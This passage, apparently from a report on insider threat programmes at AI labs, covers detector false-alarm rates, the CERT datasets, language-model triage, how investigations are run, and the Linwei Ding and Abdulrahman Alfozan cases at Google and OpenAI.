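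That gain depends on the two checks producing independent false alarms. An engineer preparing for a conference may upload many files and also work late, so an upload check and a late-night check tend to flag the same innocent people in the same week. If 20% of the innocent people flagged by the upload check also set off the late-night check, 120 false alerts remain and the precision is only 1%. A second tool adds even less when it reacts to the same event as the first. If data loss prevention software and a behaviour score both flag one upload, the analyst still has evidence of only that upload.

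A good second signal comes from a different kind of record than the first and has different innocent causes. A badge log and a file log meet this standard more often than two counts of file activity. Resignations and file copying are recorded in separate systems, but they are not fully independent signals because people who are leaving often copy family photos and payslips.

Requiring more evidence can cut false alerts. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that this reduced them from about 80 a day to 6 at a simulated company of 1,000 people. Google's software reduces false alerts by discarding a suspicious event if several colleagues with similar work did something similar at about the same time, on the assumption that they shared a business reason. For requests to internal systems, this made the lowest false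 positive rates at which the software could find simulated attacks more than 20 times lower.

Requiring two signals before opening a case can miss real problems. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) simulated 51 days at a company with three problem employees, one of whom had carelessly put a password in shared code. That person did nothing else unusual, so a two-signal rule could never flag them. Flynt added a separate scan for exposed passwords. A lab could likewise open a case after a single event of certain kinds, such as copying model weights to an outside address.

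### Simulated staff in the CERT datasets

Most detection studies use the artificial CERT data, which consists of logs of logins, emails, web visits, file copies and USB use over about 500 days. The data came out of a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer describe how they gave each imaginary employee a job, friends, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, and linked these by simple rules. For example, an unhappy employee arrives less punctually. Counterintelligence experts helped write the thefts and sabotage that the researchers then inserted into the logs.

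*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) lists the five scenarios in the latest version of the CERT dataset it discusses. None resembles a researcher taking a single page about a training method. In one, an employee browses job sites, approaches competitors and takes data on a USB drive. In another, someone logs in to a colleague's machine, searches for files and emails them home over three months. The others involve a leak to WikiLeaks, an administrator who steals a supervisor's password, and uploads to Dropbox after layoffs.

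Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real logs, so they chose most of the settings by judgement. They warn that the data can show whether software finds the heaviest 0.1% of USB users, but not whether heavy users are more likely to steal. A detector that links late arrivals to theft may only be detecting a rule the researchers wrote.

The versions also differ greatly in how many insiders they contain. To see how much this matters, imagine a detector that catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

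| Company | Staff | Insiders | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT version 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 87% |
| CERT version 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 82% |
| CERT version 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 10% |
| Invented lab, three thieves a year | 5,000 | 3 | 5% |

Jurišić and Tomičić reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used version 4.2 of the CERT dataset, while less than a quarter used version 6.2. They call the result a "performance bubble". A lab choosing a detector would most want to know how long detection takes and how many alerts an analyst would have to read to find one insider, but few of the studies reported either.

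### Recent studies with language models

Li and colleagues built RedChronos, a system in which language models read log entries and vote on whether each is malicious. Votes from models with better test results get more weight. On CERT version 4.2, the system flagged 98.7% of malicious entries and 2.2% of harmless ones, and 93% of the entries it flagged were malicious. But Li and colleagues, following earlier studies, had cut the harmless entries to fewer than 20,000. If the same error rates held across all 32.8 million entries in the full dataset, the system would raise about 7,200 true alerts and 720,000 false ones, so only 1% of the entries it flagged would be malicious.

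A similar problem affects *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026). Its system divides a person's activity into overlapping windows of ten events. One language model scores each window on 17 signs of risk, such as unusual hours or sensitive files, and another checks the scores in order for sustained bursts. This worked far better than having one model judge raw logs. It also beat an earlier system by 11.4 percentage points on F1, a score from 0 to 100% that combines precision and the detection rate.

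However, 46% of the windows in the test were malicious, and every window came from the logs of the 99 insiders. The test therefore shows how well the system separates an insider's malicious activity from the same person's normal activity, but not whether it would falsely flag the other 1,901 employees. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their precision reflects this mix. They used a sample because running the models on all 3.4 million windows was impractical, and a lab with thousands of staff would have the same difficulty.

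Angdembay examined what such a score measures, using a language model trained on daily records of harmless employees. The model gives a high score to any day whose record it predicts badly. The record includes the person's department and personality as well as their actions. When the score was based on the whole record, an insider's day of misuse scored higher than one of that person's normal days 68% of the time. When it was based only on actions, the figure rose to 85%, so the original score had partly reflected who the person was. This is hard to see with the usual way of testing detectors, because more than 99% of its comparisons are between different people.

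### From simulations to real companies

*Chimera* tests whether detectors still work when the company changes. It uses language models to simulate a month at a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, each with 20 employees. Five security experts rated the realism of the resulting logs at 4.20 out of 5, against 1.78 for CERT's. Four detectors trained on CERT data had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.96 when tested on more CERT data, but only about 0.46 or 0.47 on the new companies.

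Even that overstates how well the detectors performed. Attacks made up 30% of the new test data, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 30%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 score of 0.46. Three of the four detectors did flag everything, and the fourth was only slightly more selective.

The new companies were also simulated, so the test is evidence that the detectors had learned the habits of one artificial workforce, but it doesn't measure how well they would work in a real one. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* reports a similar weakness in an email detector set up on messages from the energy company Enron. The detector scored zero on a different organisation's email, and 0.97 after the researchers retrained it on examples from that organisation. A lab would have to retrain such a detector on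 its own data, which is unlikely to include many examples of theft.

Google's Facade avoids that need by learning only from ordinary activity. It represents each document by the people who have opened it before, and each employee by the colleagues they meet with, review code with and share managers with. It trains on real pairs of employees and documents they opened, mixed with random pairings, and learns to tell the two apart. It gives a high score when someone opens a document that people in similar positions rarely open.

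To test the software, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information unrelated to their normal work, under supervision and without taking anything out of the company. Some looked for AI research, including model weights. Their activity was mixed in with that of more than 100,000 other staff. When analysts could examine ten people a day, the software flagged three or four of the fifteen for review.

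This exercise at Google is the best public evidence on the question. The detection rate was 20–27%, whereas many studies using CERT data report more than 90%. If the examinations covered just the two weeks of the exercise, there were 100 to 140 of them, and roughly one in 35 concerned a simulated thief, which is impressive for such a rare event. But Google probably has fewer than fifteen real thieves in a normal two weeks, which would make the precision for real theft lower.

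Kantchelian and colleagues also assumed that analysts recognise every attacker they examine. The exercise favoured the software because the volunteers had to search outside their own field. Facade can't detect an employee who steals files directly related to their own job, so Google relies on other defences for that. It also doesn't cover AI agents, which have no meetings or managers to compare. These gaps are serious for an AI lab because the people who know most about a secret training method are those who work on it.

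### Triage by language models

Most of the work in triage is gathering a person's role, recent projects and related log entries, which a language model can do in seconds. After Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, introduced RedChronos in its security centre, Li and colleagues estimated from past logs that it cut the entries staff had to analyse by about 90%. They do not report how many real threats, if any, were among the entries that staff no longer saw.

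Staff could check for missed thefts by reviewing a sample of the alerts the model closed, but this is slow because thefts are rare. If a model closed 540 alerts and one was a real theft, a random sample of 50 would have about a 9% chance of including it.

*ADR* (2026) reports human review of alerts from a system that monitors employees' sessions with AI agents. Of the alerts sent to analysts, 34% were true, 17% described real but authorised activity, mostly by the company's own security testers, and 49% were false. Many of the false alerts came from complicated but harmless work, such as analysing a large body of code. The 34% precision is far above the invented lab's 0.4% at a 1% false positive rate. The base rate probably explains much of the difference, because the most frequent true alerts concerned exposed passwords and keys, which are much more common than theft.

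The choice of model can greatly affect how many innocent employees are flagged. Flynt had ten language models review the same simulated staff, first during a period when nobody had done anything wrong. Most of the models flagged one of the 48 employees, but one flagged 39. That model's final verdicts on the real suspects were as accurate as those of seven others, so a lab that compared only the verdicts would have missed the difference in false alarms.

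One simulated insider used a phone scam to get into a colleague's account. All ten models identified the scam, but in their final verdicts eight also treated the victim as a suspect. The other two detected that the suspicious session came from an unfamiliar device while the victim was working normally on their own device. This was a single incident in one imaginary company, and newer models may do better. But a real victim could face an interview or lose access because of the same error, so a person should check who was using the account before opening a case.

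Analysts should also be careful with technical explanations of a model's score. Some tools explain a score by identifying patterns inside the model that are more active on days of misuse. Angdembay tested such explanations by removing the patterns and comparing the effect to a similar edit that left them in place. In 33 of 34 runs, a modest change in how the test defined "similar" erased at least 58% of the difference or reversed it. Log entries are safer evidence for a case file.

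### Testing the programme

A year with no detected thefts may mean that nobody stole anything or that the software missed a theft. To find out which is more likely, a lab can stage thefts with harmless files. A few managers and a lawyer approve each exercise in advance, and volunteers pursue a realistic goal instead of following a script that the detection engineers have read. Analysts handle the alerts as if they were real, and someone who knows about the exercise stops it before the analysts contact the volunteer's colleagues.

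An easier method is to insert invented records into real logs. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues did this in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. They wrote fictional stories of malicious insiders and added the matching activity to that of real users. The background activity is then as messy as in a real company, but inserted records can't show whether a laptop would have logged the theft.

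Software that detects 80% of thefts will catch all five in a five-theft exercise about one time in three, so a perfect result in a small exercise doesn't prove much. Labs can combine results over several years, as long as they note when the rules changed.

A coverage check tests whether the lab is receiving the logs it needs. An engineer copies a marked test file from each type of laptop to a USB drive, a personal storage account and an outside email address, then checks that each copy was logged. The lab also compares its equipment list with the devices that have sent logs that week. If 4% of 6,000 laptops have stopped sending logs, 240 people could copy files unseen. Gaps in coverage limit the share of thefts the lab can detect. If logs cover the routes used in 70% of thefts and the software detects 80% of those thefts, the lab detects 56% overall.

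Time to detection is the time between the first suspicious act and an analyst recognising it, and the measure should include thefts that nobody found. Suppose a lab stages ten thefts and detects six, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 days. The median for those six is 2.5 days, but half of all ten took more than five days to detect or were never found. The lab should compare these delays with the time a thief needs. Five days may be soon enough to stop a slow transfer of model weights, but a thief would have taken a set of documents within minutes.

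The number of alerts closed is a poor measure because analysts can raise it by checking each alert less carefully. More useful measures are how many people the team examined for each confirmed case and how often it had to reopen an alert. Google also checks that its software does not flag certain groups of employees disproportionately often. A lab that skipped this check could repeatedly put the same innocent people through triage because their jobs or working hours are unusual.

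## Investigating a suspected insider

When an analyst can't explain an alert, an investigator takes over and has to find out what one person did without tipping off a thief or harming an innocent colleague. Working in secret protects the evidence, but if there is an innocent explanation, often only the suspect knows it, so much of the job is deciding when to drop the secrecy and ask them.

AI labs don't publish their procedures, but corporate investigations tend to follow the same sequence of steps. Two criminal cases show how parts of that process went at Google and OpenAI.

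### Opening the case

The investigator first writes down the allegation in a sentence or two, stating what the person may have done, when, and which rule it would break. A good example is "On 3 March this account copied 40 files about an unreleased model to a personal drive without approval", because the investigator can check each part against records. "This engineer may be spying for a competitor" is too broad, since almost anything in the engineer's life could seem relevant and no finding would clear them.

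A narrow allegation has a drawback too, because the investigator may find a good explanation for the 40 files and close the case without asking whether there were others. To avoid this, the investigator can keep the allegation narrow but check for earlier activity of the same kind before closing the case.

A lawyer then advises on what the company may search, which depends on the country, the employment contract and who owns the device. In the United States, involving a lawyer early can also help keep the investigation confidential. Courts generally let a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of a lawsuit, and this protection can cover an investigator's notes if the investigator works at the lawyer's direction. It does not cover the underlying facts, so the other side can still demand the logs. The company may have to give up the protection if it uses the investigator's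 report to justify a dismissal.

An investigator can reasonably wait to call a lawyer until they want to read a named person's messages or search that person's laptop. Calling one about every misdirected email would slow the team down for little benefit.

### Saving the evidence and looking back

Logs expire and employees delete files, so the investigator saves the evidence before studying it. The IT team suspends automatic deletion for the accounts concerned and copies the relevant logs to storage that the investigator can read but not change.

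For a laptop, the investigator makes a forensic image, a copy of everything on the drive, including recoverable traces of deleted files. A program calculates a hash of the original data and of the image. If the hashes match, the copy is exact, and anyone can recalculate the hash later to check that nobody has altered the image. The investigator then works on the image and locks the laptop away.

Copying a laptop's data over the network keeps the employee unaware, but it may miss deleted material and it changes the machine slightly. Taking the laptop captures more but alerts the employee that something is wrong. A company can also swap the machine on a pretext, such as a hardware upgrade. That avoids a confrontation, but an innocent employee who finds out may never trust the IT staff again.

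The investigator next does a lookback review of the person's past activity. Going further back makes the review more likely to reach the start of a theft, but also makes it slower and more intrusive. The period can differ between types of record. Several years of one person's upload logs may fit in a spreadsheet, whereas a month of their emails could take days to read and would expose a lot about their private life. It makes sense to search narrow records like upload logs a long way back, and to read messages only from around the suspicious dates in those records.

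The same review should include public sources. Company registers, conference programmes and news sites can reveal an undeclared second job if investigators search in the languages the suspect uses.

### Acting quietly or confronting the employee

Confronting a suspect too early can end the case. The Press Democrat's *Twitter worker accused of spying for Saudi Arabia heads to trial* describes Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter employee who allegedly gathered private data on users for the Saudi government in 2015. According to the US Justice Department, he fled to Saudi Arabia after managers confronted him. American police still wanted him seven years later.

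A quiet inquiry also gives the investigator time to find accomplices and learn where the data went. But it leaves a possible thief at work, and if a large transfer is still running, the company should stop it even though this will alert the person. Delay is also unfair to an innocent employee, who remains under suspicion for weeks over something they could have explained in five minutes. Over that time, more colleagues may learn of the suspicion.

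Whether to talk to the person or keep watching them in secret depends mostly on whether data is still leaving, whether the company has already saved the evidence, and whether the person could flee or destroy the only other copy. If someone made a small upload and shows no sign of having an outside employer, it is usually better to talk to them early. If the company keeps watching, it should set a date for a manager and a lawyer to decide whether the secrecy is still justified.

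### The interview

Two people usually conduct the interview, so that one can ask questions while the other takes notes and can later testify to what the employee said. The investigator prepares a few questions whose answers are already in the records, such as where the employee is working that day. A false answer to one of these is more informative than nervousness, because innocent people get nervous too.

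Investigators disagree about when to show an employee the evidence. If the employee sees the log first, they can shape a story to fit it. Holding it back tests whether they mention other uploads unprompted, but an honest person may have forgotten a transfer from eight months ago and will look evasive. A fair compromise is to ask an open question first, then show the log and let the employee explain it.

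A video interview is quick to arrange and less alarming than a summons to an office. When meeting in person, the investigator can be sure where the employee is and can collect the laptop as soon as the conversation ends.

If a company lawyer joins the interview in the United States, the lawyer should explain that they represent the company and not the employee. American lawyers call this an Upjohn warning, after a 1981 Supreme Court case. Unlike police questioning someone in custody, a private employer doesn't have to tell an employee about the right to silence. But if the police direct the company's questions or searches, the defence can argue that the company was acting for the government and was bound by the same limits as the police. So once the police are involved, the investigator should record who asked for each step and why.

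### Cutting access and recovering the data

When a company cuts off a suspect's access, it should disable the account, open sessions, laptop, badge, any API keys, and any AI agents still working on the person's behalf, all within the same few minutes. If it disables only some of these, the suspect learns about the inquiry while they still have enough access to act.

During a quiet inquiry, the company can remove access in stages, starting with the access that could do the most damage. It might let temporary access to model weights expire, or move the person to a less sensitive task. This limits the possible loss without an obvious confrontation, but a security-minded engineer may notice losing several permissions in one week.

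The company can ask the employee to delete the data and sign a statement confirming the deletion. This takes an hour and doesn't require a search of anyone's private account, and the signed statement is useful evidence if it turns out to be false. However, this approach relies on the suspected employee to tell the truth. Deletion can also destroy the records that would show what the employee took, whether they opened it and whether they shared it.

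If the files are valuable, the company should first ask the employee for consent to copy the relevant part of the account, and supervise the deletion afterwards. If the employee objects because the account also holds family photos or medical letters, an outside examiner can search it and give the company only its own files. If the employee still refuses, the company may have to seek a court order, which takes longer but doesn't require the employee's consent.

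### Discipline or the police

An employer can dismiss someone on weaker evidence than a criminal conviction requires. Most careless transfers call for no more than a warning. The case for going to the police is stronger when the data is more valuable and the signs of intent are clearer.

Unlike a company, police can search a home, seize personal devices and arrest someone before a flight. Although Google hosted Ding's personal accounts, the FBI obtained a warrant to search their contents, according to the US Department of Justice indictment.

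A company that refers a case to law enforcement loses control of the timing and publicity. Its engineers may spend days testifying about why a document was secret, and the defence will look for faults in the company's security. A mistaken referral can also do an innocent person far more harm than a mistaken interview. In Ding's case, according to The Wire China, at least 18 officers came to the house at six in the morning, broke down the door and handcuffed Ding at gunpoint.

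A lab can reduce the risk of a rushed decision by getting to know the local FBI office, or its equivalent elsewhere, before it has a suspect. Investigators can then ask how much evidence the agency would want and how much notice it would need.

### Linwei Ding's last month at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres, which gave him legitimate access to the files at issue. Prosecutors say he began uploading them in May 2022. In June, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either the offer or the company.

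The main events of the investigation took six weeks:

| Date | Ding | Google and the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | Uploads files to a second personal account while in China | Google detects the activity within days |
| 4 and 6 December | A colleague scans Ding's badge in California | |
| 8 December | Says he has no plans to leave and signs a deletion statement; the colleague scans the badge again | A Google investigator interviews him and closes the case |
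| 14 December | Books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Google does not know |
| 26 December | Resigns, giving 5 January as his last day | |
| 28 December | Tries to open many internal documents, some of them off limits | Google's logs record the attempts |
| About 29 December | Deletes thousands of PDFs from his work laptop | Google learns of Zhisuan, cuts access, finds the earlier uploads and reviews camera footage |
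| 4 January 2024 | | Google collects his laptop and phone from his home |
| 5 January | | Google refers the case to the FBI |
| 6 January | | The FBI searches his home |
| 13 January | | The FBI searches his two personal accounts under a warrant |

The Wire China's account of the trial explains why the first inquiry ended quickly. Google had noticed 66 files, some of which contained information about employees, and worried that Ding might be about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, held a video call with him at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding looked slightly dishevelled.

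Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work, and denied having or wanting another job. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted all non-public information from Google. According to the indictment, he did not mention the more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier.

Fuller asked sensible questions but accepted answers that Google could have checked. Ding's badge had opened a door in California that day, while his laptop's internet address should have shown that he was in China. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag this conflict, although its monitoring system was designed to catch them. The investment firm MiraclePlus had also published Ding's name and a description of Zhisuan on 25 November, the day after he spoke at its event in Beijing.

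Google's security staff told the court that one system records about 3 trillion data points a day, and that the software tracking uploads and downloads records 6 million events. Those volumes help explain why nobody noticed Ding among the whole workforce in 2022. They are a weaker excuse for December 2023, when Google already had his name and needed to check only his uploads. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, called Google's insider threat work "horrific" in an interview with The Wire China.

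Google reopened the case because someone outside the company told it about Ding's presentation in Beijing. An hour later, Google suspended his access to its internal network but did not yet lock his laptop. At 7:30 the next morning, he entered the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Half an hour later he began deleting PDFs and emptied the trash folder, and Google locked the laptop half an hour after that.

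The gap did not ruin the case, because the laptop had logged the deletions and the FBI later found the files in Ding's personal account. It could have ruined the case if Ding had also wiped that account.

The colleague in the badge footage was Ding's intern. She told the court that he had not said he was going to China to raise money, and that people often scanned badges for each other after Google began requiring office attendance. The footage still explained the conflict between the two logs, provided evidence that Ding had tried to hide his absence, and gave Google a witness.

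### What an earlier lookback would have changed

Ding's last bulk upload, on 2 May 2023, came 220 days before the interview. Google would have missed it by reviewing only the 90 days before the interview, the minimum period that Gardner and colleagues suggest for staff who resign.

| Period searched on 8 December 2023 | What it would have added |
|---|---|
| 90 days | The December upload and the conflict between badge and location |
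| 120 days | A product video that Ding uploaded in August and opened to anyone with the link |
| 1 year | The last of the confidential files, up to 2 May 2023 |
| 19 months | The first uploads, in May 2022 |

Reviewing Ding's uploads over the full period would have revealed the most. The Wire China reports that he uploaded 129 files on 21 May 2022 and nearly 600 in the first three months, so a chart of his daily uploads would have had an enormous spike at the start. His average of about three files a day over 346 days obscures that spike. The converted PDFs had got past Google's software, but an investigator who opened a few of them would have recognised the contents.

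A lookback on 8 December could not have stopped the copying, which had ended long before. It is also unclear whether Google lost anything more in the three weeks before it reopened the case. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the alleged trade secrets to anyone or opened the notes again after uploading them.

Google referred the case to the FBI two days before Ding's flight, and the FBI had to get a warrant within hours. The main benefit of a referral on 8 December would have been time, since the FBI would have had about a month.

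That gain depended on keeping the lookback secret. Ding was in China when Fuller called, and had written to a Zhisuan employee that he wouldn't dare return to the United States for some time. If Google had confronted him with 1,000 files on that call, he could have stayed in China. Fuller's apparent satisfaction may even have encouraged him to come back later that month. It would have been better for Google to search the records before speaking to him, and then ask the FBI whether to interview him at all.

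### What the courts decided about Ding

The indictment sets out what prosecutors intended to prove, so it is not a neutral history. In January 2026, after deliberating for less than three hours, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The verdict means the jury accepted the legal elements of each count, but it doesn't establish every detail in the indictment or the news coverage.

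For the theft counts, prosecutors had to prove that Ding took trade secrets to benefit someone other than Google, knowing that this would injure the company. For the espionage counts, they had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected to it. In August the judge overturned all seven espionage convictions. In September he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day on the theft counts, each of which carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing, so the remaining convictions could still be overturned.

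Ding's lawyers argued that the files were personal notes that helped him remember his work, and that being a bad employee is not a crime. They also disputed the value of what he took. Prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets among more than 1,200 documents, less than a tenth. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, thought it very implausible that anyone could use the documents to replicate Google's system. The jury was not persuaded, but investigators at other companies should take the point seriously. A count of files may be enough to open a case, but engineers will need to explain to a court which documents were secret and why they mattered.

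The judge also kept the jury from hearing Ding's interview with the FBI on the day of the search, in which he said he took the notes only for his career. The agents had told him he was not under arrest, but they had not read him his rights, and the judge found that he could not reasonably have believed he was free to leave. Prosecutors won without the interview because they had the logs, the files and the statement he signed for Google.

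### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, began with a physical device. Mint's *Inside OpenAI's Security Scare* reports that OpenAI's technical surveillance countermeasures team, which looks for hidden microphones and cameras, found a recorder in a San Francisco conference room on 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Alfozan denies the resulting charge, and no court has yet decided whether he put the recorder there.

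Teams that search for such devices combine several methods because each has gaps. A radio scanner can find a bug that is transmitting, but not one that only saves sound to a memory card. A non-linear junction detector sends out radio waves and picks up the distinctive response of electronic components, so it can find a bug that is switched off. It is less useful near a television, which contains many similar components, so someone has to look behind the set.

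If a team sweeps a room for bugs every 30 days, a bug installed on a random date will stay there for 15 days on average before the next sweep. An irregular schedule is safer than a fixed one, since an insider who knows the dates can remove the device before a sweep and put it back afterwards. Investigators believe this recorder had been in place for about two days.

Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there. The room had no camera at the time. Investigators used other cameras to place him near it on ten days in September, according to Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026). One of those days was 28 September, when someone compiled the recorder's software and,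 prosecutors allege, Alfozan installed it.

An employee has many reasons to walk past a conference room, so this footage was weak evidence by itself. Records of what he had asked AI tools were more specific. About six weeks before the alleged installation, he allegedly asked an internal OpenAI assistant which rooms held at least six people and where outside partners usually met. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building a continuous audio recorder and encrypting its memory card. The complaint, which does not charge his wife, ties that account to Alfozan through shared identifiers and internet addresses.

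Staff ask about meeting rooms all the time, so the August questions looked suspicious only after OpenAI found the recorder. This is a good reason to keep the logs of internal assistants even if no rule monitors them.

### Waiting for the arrest

OpenAI worked with the FBI instead of questioning Alfozan as soon as it suspected him, and by 5 October there was a camera in the room. Gioino reports that it filmed him checking behind the television that afternoon. The same day, he left a bag in a printer room, where security staff searched it and found his wallet, his identification and a second board of the same model as the recorder.

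The security staff removed the board. Alfozan collected the bag from lost property the next day and complained in writing that someone had stolen a bank card, about $500 in cash, headphones and other items, but he did not list the board.

Leaving the board in place would have made him less likely to suspect an investigation, but he could have installed it or thrown it away. The complaint about stolen items shows why searchers should photograph a bag's contents and have a witness present. Otherwise the defence can question the honesty of the people who found the most important evidence.

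Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. The complaint, as quoted by The National, said he might leave sooner if he learned of the case. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. If OpenAI had dismissed him before the arrest, he would have had a warning and a reason to change his flight.

The delay may have given a suspected eavesdropper several more days inside the company, but it let OpenAI and the FBI obtain footage of him at the television and a second board lying beside his identification. It was probably worth it, since OpenAI already had the recorder and could watch the room. Waiting would have been harder to justify if he had been copying model weights.

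In a statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had used its models to understand the listening device and trace it to a specific employee. A language model could plausibly read the recorder's software, identify its parts and search months of logs for related questions. OpenAI has not published enough detail to show how much of this its models did.

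Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, had no inside knowledge of the inquiry but thought that people had done the main work and that the story was also good marketing. He added that careless handling of the device in this case could have destroyed fingerprints or DNA. Anyone who finds a suspicious device should photograph it where it is, touch it as little as possible and wear gloves. If police are likely to become involved, it may be best to let them remove it.

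OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files. Its public statement described the recorder as sophisticated. Prosecutors noted in the complaint that Amazon listed the same model of board for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. The recorder could still be sophisticated, because most of the sophistication in such a device would be in its software.

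### The case against Alfozan so far

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with a single offence under the federal Wiretap Act. The offence covers intercepting a conversation or trying to, and the maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government, although senior officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security.

In October, prosecutors argued in a memo that he should stay in jail until trial. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* summarises the memo. Prosecutors said he had exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also described photographs on his phone of another hidden recorder and of equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October, mainly because of the flight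 risk.

The defence has offered innocent explanations for much of this. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that, according to his lawyers, he had travelled to and from Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years and was about to start parental leave. The lawyers also said that immigration rules required his wife to leave the country by 12 October, and that electronic devices at his home monitored heating, water use and a cat's litter box. His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations wholly out of character. These points weaken the claim that he was fleeing, but they do not explain the recorder or the board in his bag.

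By late November the suggestion of espionage looked much weaker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or, as some had speculated, was a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete. On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

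The evidence on the actual charge seems to have grown at the same time. At that hearing, prosecutors said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of which appeared to capture meetings at OpenAI. They also said his computer held trade-secret material, but an engineer may have had a legitimate reason to hold it, so its presence doesn't prove theft. The recordings could be much more damaging if a court accepts the prosecutors' account of them, because the original complaint could not show that the recorder had captured anything.

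Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for more time. The jury could convict him without deciding what he wanted the recordings for.

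## Watching for theft when staff leave

Google found most of Linwei Ding's uploads only in the week he resigned. A resignation is a good time to check someone's records, because people are especially tempted to copy files when they are about to leave. They will soon lose access, the threat of dismissal no longer deters them, and their next employer may value what they know. Many also feel they own work they have spent years on.

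### When departing staff take files

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) describes two kinds of thief, based on 48 cases from CERT's files. The "entitled independent" acts alone and mostly takes work they contributed to. The "ambitious leader" recruits colleagues and wants material from outside their own project, often to start a rival business. *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, Hanley and Mundie, 2012) found that many of the thieves in CERT's files had taken material within 30 days of leaving, and recommended extra monitoring for that last month.

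These cases probably exaggerate the pattern. Employers search departing employees' records more often than anyone else's, so a theft by someone who stays is more likely to go unnoticed. Thirty days is also short, since CERT's research chemist copied documents for four months before leaving and Ding's last bulk upload came almost eight months before his resignation.

Even so, focusing on leavers makes detection much easier. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 staff at the invented lab described earlier leave each year, and that two of the lab's three thefts a year happen in a leaver's last month. One leaver in 250 then steals in that month, while the chance that an employee steals in any other month is about one in 60,000. Among leavers, software that detects 80% of thefts and flags 1% of innocent people would raise 1.6 true alerts and about 5 false ones a year. About 24% of its alerts would be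 correct, compared with 0.4% when the lab checks everyone every month.

Precision would be lower in practice because departing staff who steal nothing often copy personal files. If the software flagged 10% of these people, only about 3% of alerts would involve theft. That would still be only one alert a week, so an analyst could check each one properly.

### The critical pathway

Some researchers have tried to identify risky employees before they resign. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes a "critical pathway" that many harmful insiders seem to follow. It starts with a predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules. The person then comes under stress, perhaps from debt, a divorce or a missed promotion, and begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues. The employer ignores the problem or handles it so badly that the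 person's grievance grows. If the person also has access to valuable data, they have both a motive and an opportunity to steal it.

The employer's response is the most useful part of the model, because a lab can change how it responds. A manager who deals fairly with a complaint about credit for a research result may prevent a theft without knowing it.

The model is poor at predicting what one person will do. It comes from studying people who had already done harm, and an investigator looking back from a theft can nearly always find something stressful in the thief's life. Suppose 1,000 of the invented lab's staff have a serious worry or grievance this year. Even if all three thieves are among them, the other 997 steal nothing. A lab that opened a case on all 1,000 would mostly be investigating people for being ill, in debt or unhappy at work. These signs are a better reason to offer help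 than to open a case, and an investigator should give them weight only when the logs already show something odd.

### A departure, step by step

When someone resigns, human resources tells the insider risk team, ideally within the hour. The team then suspends automatic deletion of that person's logs and reviews their activity over at least the previous 90 days. At half an hour per leaver, the hypothetical lab would spend 250 hours a year on these reviews. It should review everyone who leaves, so that no one can infer from a review that they are under suspicion.

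The lab then removes access in a planned order. On the day of the resignation, it can end access to model weights and to projects the person no longer needs, while leaving access to email and handover documents until the last day. If it dismisses someone, it should end all access during the dismissal meeting. In either case, the lab ultimately closes everything it would close for a suspect, along with shared folders, and changes any passwords the person shared with colleagues. Someone should then test that the old login fails.

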